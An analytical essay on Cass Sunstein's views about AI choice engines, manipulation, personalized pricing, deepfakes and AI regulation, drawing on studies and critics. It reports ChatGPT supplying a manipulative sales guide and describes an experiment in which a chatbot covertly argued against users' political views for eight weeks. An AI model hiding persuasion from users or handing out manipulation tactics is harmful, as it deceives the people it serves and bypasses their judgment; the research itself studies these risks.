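Amine Allouah and colleagues ran a more direct test in "What Is Your AI Agent Buying?" (2025). They built a mock online store, had AI models shop there, and randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. All the models favored products in the top row, but their column preferences varied. Since the positions were random, these preferences were bias, and the variation in column preferences looks more like quirks of each model than a habit copied from people. Newer models may behave differently.

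The models in that experiment were less likely to buy products labeled as sponsored and more likely to buy those the platform endorsed. The first result is reassuring about labeled advertising, but the second is less so because a platform can endorse whatever it most wants to sell. Neither result covers the case that worries Sunstein most, in which the engine's owner profits from bad advice and the user cannot tell.

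To show how little skill that would take, he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car. It gave him ten techniques, along with some remarks about ethics. One technique was to quote the monthly payment instead of the total price, which would work well on a buyer like the commuter. Thaler had seen the danger by 2012, when he wrote that choice engines should make their business models public and that regulators might have to audit them. Sunstein also wants legal safeguards against deceptive and manipulative engines.

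### Whether an opt-out protects judgment

Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay from an organization that trains and funds people who build AI, objects to choice engines even if they are honest and accurate. Suppose the commuter follows an engine's advice on every important decision for ten years. Each recommendation is good, and she is free to refuse it. But she has stopped weighing her options for herself, and John Stuart Mill argued in "On Liberty" that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use. By the end, she is poorly equipped to know when she should refuse. A dishonest engine could also exploit her easily.

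The essay defines agency as the ability to get what you want, and autonomy as deciding for yourself what to want. It argues that Sunstein protects only agency. His engines steer people toward what they would choose if they were informed and unbiased, so somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. If the retiree wants a convertible now and is happy to live more cheaply later, that could be present bias or simply what he likes. In practice the engine would decide which it is, and its earlier advice would already have shaped his tastes.

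The evidence for the decline in judgment is thin so far. Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with ChatGPT did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. That is a real loss of learning, but learning is the purpose of practice problems and is not why most people buy a refrigerator.

Sunstein's own writings contain a partial answer. In "Liberal AI" he reads Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek as defending free choice mainly because people usually know their own circumstances better than any official does. An engine that asks users what they want, and lets them overrule it, uses that knowledge. "Choosing Not to Choose" adds that handing over a decision is also a choice. People have limited time and attention, and someone who lets an engine compare insurance policies may have more of both for a decision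 about work or family. Insisting that they compare the policies themselves would also be paternalistic.

This is a good answer for decisions people are glad to be rid of. Without choice engines, many people just take the default or the lowest price, so the answer also corrects the essay's picture, in which they appear to deliberate over their purchases.

It works less well against the slow loss of judgment. Delegating is a free choice when a person can tell which decisions to hand over and whether the engine deserves trust, and the essay predicts that this ability will fade. Sunstein knows that Mill cared about more than knowledge. Cosmos Institute quotes Sunstein's remark that the words of "On Liberty" are epistemic "but the music is romantic". The essay makes a similar point about Hayek, who thought people gain much of their knowledge by choosing and living with the results. The commuter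 will still learn from driving the car, but she will learn less about how to pick one.

Sunstein also does not settle who decides what counts as a bias. In *Back to Mill?*, Sunstein (2019) says regulators should respect people's choices about their own lives only if those choices are adequately informed, so someone else must judge whether they are. "Brave New World?" imagines a "Keep It Simple" engine and a "Tell Me Everything" engine, and suggests, as one option, that AI could assign people to one or the other by predicting which they would pick if they were informed and unbiased. The engine would then also determine how much thinking its users do.

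Sunstein had conceded in *Choosing Not to Choose* that learning and forming one's own preferences and values can be reasons to make people choose actively. Choice engines could allow for this. Bastani and colleagues also tested a version of the chatbot that gave students hints instead of answers, and it largely avoided the harm to their exam results. A choice engine for cars could work the same way. It would show the commuter the price difference and the yearly fuel savings, ask how long she expects to keep the car, and let her draw the conclusion.

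## Manipulation, consumer harm and the rules for AI

A seller can quote a monthly payment instead of the total price, as in ChatGPT's sales guide, without lying, and the buyer can still refuse. Sunstein has been trying to explain what is wrong with such techniques since at least 2015, first in journal articles and then in the book "Manipulation" (2025). His answer shapes what he wants the law to do about AI.

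### What counts as manipulation

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) defines an attempt to influence people as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage their capacity for reflective choice. The word "sufficiently" makes this a matter of degree, because few choices rest on reflection alone. Subliminal advertising is clearly manipulative, a deer warning sign clearly is not, and a website redesign that draws customers to the most expensive products is a borderline case.

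Sunstein separates manipulation from coercion and lying. A law that fines drivers for not wearing a seatbelt is coercion, which usually works in the open. A marketer who says a product cures baldness, knowing it does not, is lying. But a father who presses his adult child to visit by saying that he spent years raising them and may not live much longer could be manipulating them, even if everything he says is true. Most nudges fit none of these categories. Reminding someone that a bill is due changes what they do by giving them a fact to think about.

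In *Manipulation*, Sunstein doubts that one definition can cover every case, and offers two. A hostile reviewer in the Morning Star, a British left-wing newspaper, complains that the introductory chapters reach no final definition. In his own summary of the book's ideas, *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*, Sunstein calls manipulation "trickery", which is narrower than the definition in the 2015 article. That article counts a nostalgic sales pitch for a slide projector as mild manipulation, even though the customers know that someone is selling them something.

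Under the broader definition, one of Sunstein's favorite nudges, automatic enrollment in green energy, seems manipulative because it works largely through inertia and hardly engages people's reflection. Both the article and the book include it among the examples that readers should test. Sunstein holds that nudges are generally not manipulative and that governments should not use those that are.

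Sunstein's best defense is that a default does not have to be secret to work. George Loewenstein and colleagues showed in 2015 that defaults on a medical form still influenced people who had been told about them. A default therefore differs from a trick, which fails once people see through it, but telling people about a default also does not make them think the choice through.

Sunstein objects to manipulation because it treats people without respect, and because it replaces their judgment about their own lives with that of someone who usually knows less about them and may want their money. *Manipulation As Theft* (Sunstein, 2022) argues that either objection is enough to support a moral right not to be manipulated. A legal right is harder to draft, because a vague ban could cover most advertising and much of politics. *The Right Not To Be Manipulated* (Sunstein, 2025), a chapter of the book,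 therefore suggests that the law start with the most egregious practices.

One possible example of manipulation is a purchase with a hard-to-find term that commits the buyer to monthly payments. In *Cass Sunstein on Liberalism and Rights in the Age of AI* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen objected that this is simply fraud. Sunstein replied that it is almost like fraud, but that if the term is there, it is only manipulation. He wants buyers to be able to get out of such contracts.

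The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, tried to deal with a related practice in 2024 with a rule that would have made canceling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025 because the agency had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits, the kind of analysis Sunstein used to oversee at OIRA.

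### Hidden and open persuasion

Sunstein told the Academy of Sciences and Letters in *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026) that AI, algorithms and social media create a particular capacity to manipulate people. His book opens with a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts, and the same was true of negative posts. Sunstein rightly concludes that Facebook had power over its users' emotions, but the effect in this experiment was very small. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote roughly one fewer positive word per thousand.

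To test hidden influence by a chatbot, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and people in one of those groups then each had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds.

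Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts equal about 1 and 21 percentage points. Much of the gap may come from how much persuasion people received, since the hidden arguments appeared only when the topic came up and the open conversation was entirely about the policy. In ordinary use, people would also encounter hidden persuasion only when the topic came up. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a persuasive conversation.

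Open persuasion by AI is powerful when people take part in it. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity. Its advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information very quickly. After coaching, human experts could tie with an AI limited to human writing speed and length.

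These results are awkward for Sunstein, because the influence that moved people most was the kind he worries about less. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) makes a distinction similar to Sunstein's between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which uses deception to get around that process. But people who receive claims faster than they can check them may not be reflecting much either, so even an open conversation could be manipulative under the 2015 definition.

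The experiment is weaker evidence about shopping, because a chatbot used to change political opinions has to compete with the news, friends and years of habit, while a hidden fee only has to work once, at the moment of payment.

### Prices that exploit mistakes

Sunstein explained the argument of his book *Algorithmic Harm* (2025), written with the Harvard law professor Oren Bar-Gill, in an interview of the same name with Barry Ritholtz for At the Money, a Bloomberg podcast. Sellers' algorithms can set a different price for each customer. Sunstein thinks it is basically acceptable for them to charge wealthier people more, but harmful for them to exploit a customer's lack of information or behavioral bias, such as unrealistic optimism about how long a product will last.

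Suppose a repair plan for a phone costs the seller $40 to provide. The wealthier of two well-informed buyers values it at $100 and the poorer at $60. A third buyer thinks it is worth $150, but has misunderstood what it covers and would really get $30 of value from it. If the seller must charge everyone the same price, it earns most at $100. The poorer buyer then goes without, and the mistaken buyer loses $70. An algorithm that charges each person $5 less than they are willing to pay changes the results:

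| | Wealthier buyer | Poorer buyer | Mistaken buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer thinks the plan is worth | $100 | $60 | $150 |
| What it is really worth to them | $100 | $60 | $30 |
| Personalized price | $95 | $55 | $145 |
| Buyer's gain or loss | +$5 | +$5 | −$115 |
| Seller's profit | +$55 | +$15 | +$105 |
| Combined gain or loss | +$60 | +$20 | −$10 |

Pricing based on what people can pay brings in the poorer buyer, and everyone involved gains. But when the price is based on a buyer's misunderstanding, someone who was already losing money loses another $45. That sale also wastes $10 whatever the price, because the plan costs that much more to provide than it is worth to the buyer.

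Regulation is difficult because the algorithm may not distinguish wealthy buyers from confused ones. Both may be willing to pay a lot, and they can look the same in the data. A seller who only set the algorithm to maximize profit could exploit buyers' mistakes without intending to.

The same applies to quality. Sunstein sees nothing wrong with offering a fragile tennis racket to someone who rarely plays and a solid one to someone who plays every day, if both know what they are getting. But if the daily player cannot tell the difference, the algorithm could sell them the fragile one.

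Sunstein first proposes ordinary consumer protection: helping people understand what they are buying and correcting for biases such as inattention. He does not want heavy-handed regulation. He also proposes a right to algorithmic transparency, so that the public can learn what a company such as Amazon has its algorithm do, within limits that respect the company's legitimate rights.

Transparency will do little if it only gives shoppers more text to skip, as the civil servants skipped the fine print on their lunch form. A New York law that took effect in 2025 makes sellers state when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. The mistaken buyer and the other two would all see that notice, but it would not tell any of them why their price was high. Regulators could learn more by comparing prices with what customers knew about the product, or with how much they later used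 it.

In the interview Sunstein also says that algorithms, and not only users' own choices, can put people in echo chambers, because clicks earn money.

### Deepfakes

Rules against manipulation in the United States have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that the amendment protected a man who had lied about receiving the Medal of Honor, partly because other people could correct the lie. In *Falsehoods and the First Amendment*, Sunstein (2020) agrees that many lies deserve protection, since officials make mistakes and fear of punishment can silence true statements too. But he thinks the Court put too much faith in correction.

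Sunstein would let the government regulate or ban a deepfake if the video threatens serious personal embarrassment or damage to someone's reputation, and if it is neither reasonably obvious nor prominently disclosed that the video is fake. The government could ban a convincing, unlabeled deepfake of a candidate endorsing Hitler, but not one of the Beatles playing Taylor Swift songs, because nobody would believe it.

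Sunstein would treat deepfakes more strictly than written lies because, he argues, part of the mind goes on believing a video even after a person learns it is fake. This is hard to reconcile with his own test, which exempts any deepfake with a prominent label. If a video still influences people who know it is fake, a label should not be enough. The test is easier to defend as a compromise with free speech, on the grounds that a label on the video itself does more good than a correction viewers may never see.

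Sunstein wanted platforms to go further than governments, because the First Amendment does not bind platforms. Facebook had announced a ban, but only on AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. The ban would not have covered a silent deepfake of the attorney general looking drunk, or a misleading clip made with ordinary editing software.

Sunstein wrote about the subject for a wider audience in *Can the Government Regulate Deepfakes?* (2021), which ran on January 7 in the Wall Street Journal, not in Bloomberg Opinion. *Deepfakes* (Sunstein, 2025), a chapter of "Manipulation", calls for strong steps against deepfakes that cause economic or political harm. Such harm goes beyond damage to reputation, so the steps could cover a flattering fake of a candidate rescuing a child.

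Courts may not agree with Sunstein. In October 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes, partly because the judge considered counterspeech a better remedy. Sunstein rejects that reasoning, which also appears in *Alvarez*.

### Whether AI has free speech

In his conversation with Cowen, Sunstein said that an AI system has no more right to free speech than a toaster, even a talking one, but the people who make and use it do have rights. If the government forbade people to ask Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, any question about Israel, it would violate their right to receive information. A film projector has no rights either, but a government that suppresses a film violates the rights of the people who made it.

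Sunstein supported this with a Supreme Court case about the rights of Americans who had invited a foreign communist to speak. The case appears to be *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the Court recognized that listeners had an interest in hearing the speaker but still let officials keep him out of the country. Listeners' rights may therefore protect AI output less than Sunstein's example suggests.

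Cowen wondered whether a company could get full protection for its AI's answers by having an employee edit each one slightly. Sunstein answered that courts should look at what the speech is and why the government wants to regulate it. A candidate's speech is protected even if AI wrote nearly all of it, while commercial fraud is unprotected no matter how much a person contributed. So the AI's lack of rights makes little difference in most disputes.

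Cowen also asked which manipulations most endanger America. Sunstein named political information that makes it hard for people to see what the world is like. But the right he proposes would start with people who lose money or time, and he wants to leave a lot of room for free tweeting. His legal proposals are most concrete on commerce. His book also covers political deepfakes, so the Morning Star exaggerates when it says the book is entirely about economic decisions.

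### Precaution and catastrophe

Sunstein generally evaluates regulations by comparing their costs and benefits. In his 2005 book "Laws of Fear", he defends this approach against the precautionary principle, the view that regulators should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. His main objection is that regulating and not regulating often both risk serious harm. A country that rejects nuclear power as a precaution may burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Taken literally, the principle forbids both building the nuclear plant and refusing to build it. People overlook this because they focus on whichever danger is more vivid.

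Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes. "Laws of Fear" already includes an "anti-catastrophe principle", which he developed in the article "Maximin" (2020) and the book "Averting Catastrophe" (2021). Maximin is a rule for choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He thinks it is usually a terrible rule for regulators but can make sense when the worst case is disastrous and nobody can say how likely it is.

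Suppose a new technology would bring $100 billion in benefits if it goes well and do $10 trillion in damage if it goes badly. A ban would give up the benefits and cost another $20 billion. If p is the probability of disaster, the expected value of allowing the technology, in billions of dollars, is:

100 × (1 − p) − 10,000 × p = 100 − 10,100 × p

Allowing the technology is better than losing $20 billion as long as the risk, p, is below about 1.2%. A regulator who knew the risk was 0.1% should allow it. A regulator with no idea of the risk cannot do this calculation and would favor the ban under maximin, because losing $20 billion is better than losing $10 trillion.

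The example also shows why Sunstein distrusts maximin. The rule would require the ban even if the possible benefits were $5 trillion, because it depends only on the worst case. He warns regulators to be cautious about blocking a technology that might produce something close to a miracle. Many people expect both miracles and disasters from AI, so his exception does not settle whether to restrict it.

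It is also unclear whether the risk from AI counts as unknown. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and the median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. If these guesses are good enough to use as probabilities, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify expensive precautions, provided they work. If not, the exception for unknown probabilities applies. Either way, it is hard to conclude that regulators can ignore the danger.

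### How opponents of new AI rules use his work

Two recent works that argue against new AI rules cite Sunstein. In *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform* (2025), the International Center for Law & Economics advised the White House's science office to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while it gathers evidence. In *Law Proofing the Future*, an article in a Harvard law journal, Dickinson (2026) says that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then bad legislation, and that courts can handle most problems with general rules about harm and contracts.

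Dickinson and ICLE both cite Sunstein's academic work, not his columns. Dickinson cites the opening pages of "Laws of Fear" on lawmakers who act out of fear. ICLE quotes a line from "Maximin" about regulators who cannot assign probabilities to outcomes. Neither mentions the exception for catastrophe. The omission matters more for ICLE because it uses the line to support waiting, while in Sunstein's article the line describes one of the conditions under which it may make sense to guard against the worst case.

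ICLE argues that waiting has "option value" because regulators can write better rules once they know more. It cites a 1974 article by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which was about irreversible environmental damage. Their argument favors delaying whichever step people cannot undo. A catastrophe may be impossible to reverse, while a bad rule can be repealed, though with difficulty. Sunstein has used option value to defend precautions against irreversible harm.

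The center's main precedent is a 2004 law that kept the Federal Aviation Administration from setting safety rules for people aboard commercial spacecraft until it had more experience. The industry grew, and regulators learned from the flights. But passengers had to give informed consent, and the agency kept its power to protect the public on the ground. The precedent supports waiting when the people at risk have accepted the risk, though most people whom an AI accident might harm will not have done so.

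Dickinson and Sunstein also disagree about whether existing law is enough. Dickinson writes that "fraud is still fraud". Sunstein wants new protection against manipulation because a term that is technically visible but hard to notice may not be fraud.

Supporters of stricter rules reply that waiting may teach regulators very little. "Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, argues that AI companies hold much of the evidence regulators need and have little reason to share it. The paper recommends starting with rules that produce evidence, such as requirements to document systems, report incidents and let outsiders examine the most powerful models. Sunstein's right to algorithmic transparency would produce similar evidence about prices by letting regulators find out whether sellers are setting them to exploit consumers' mistakes.
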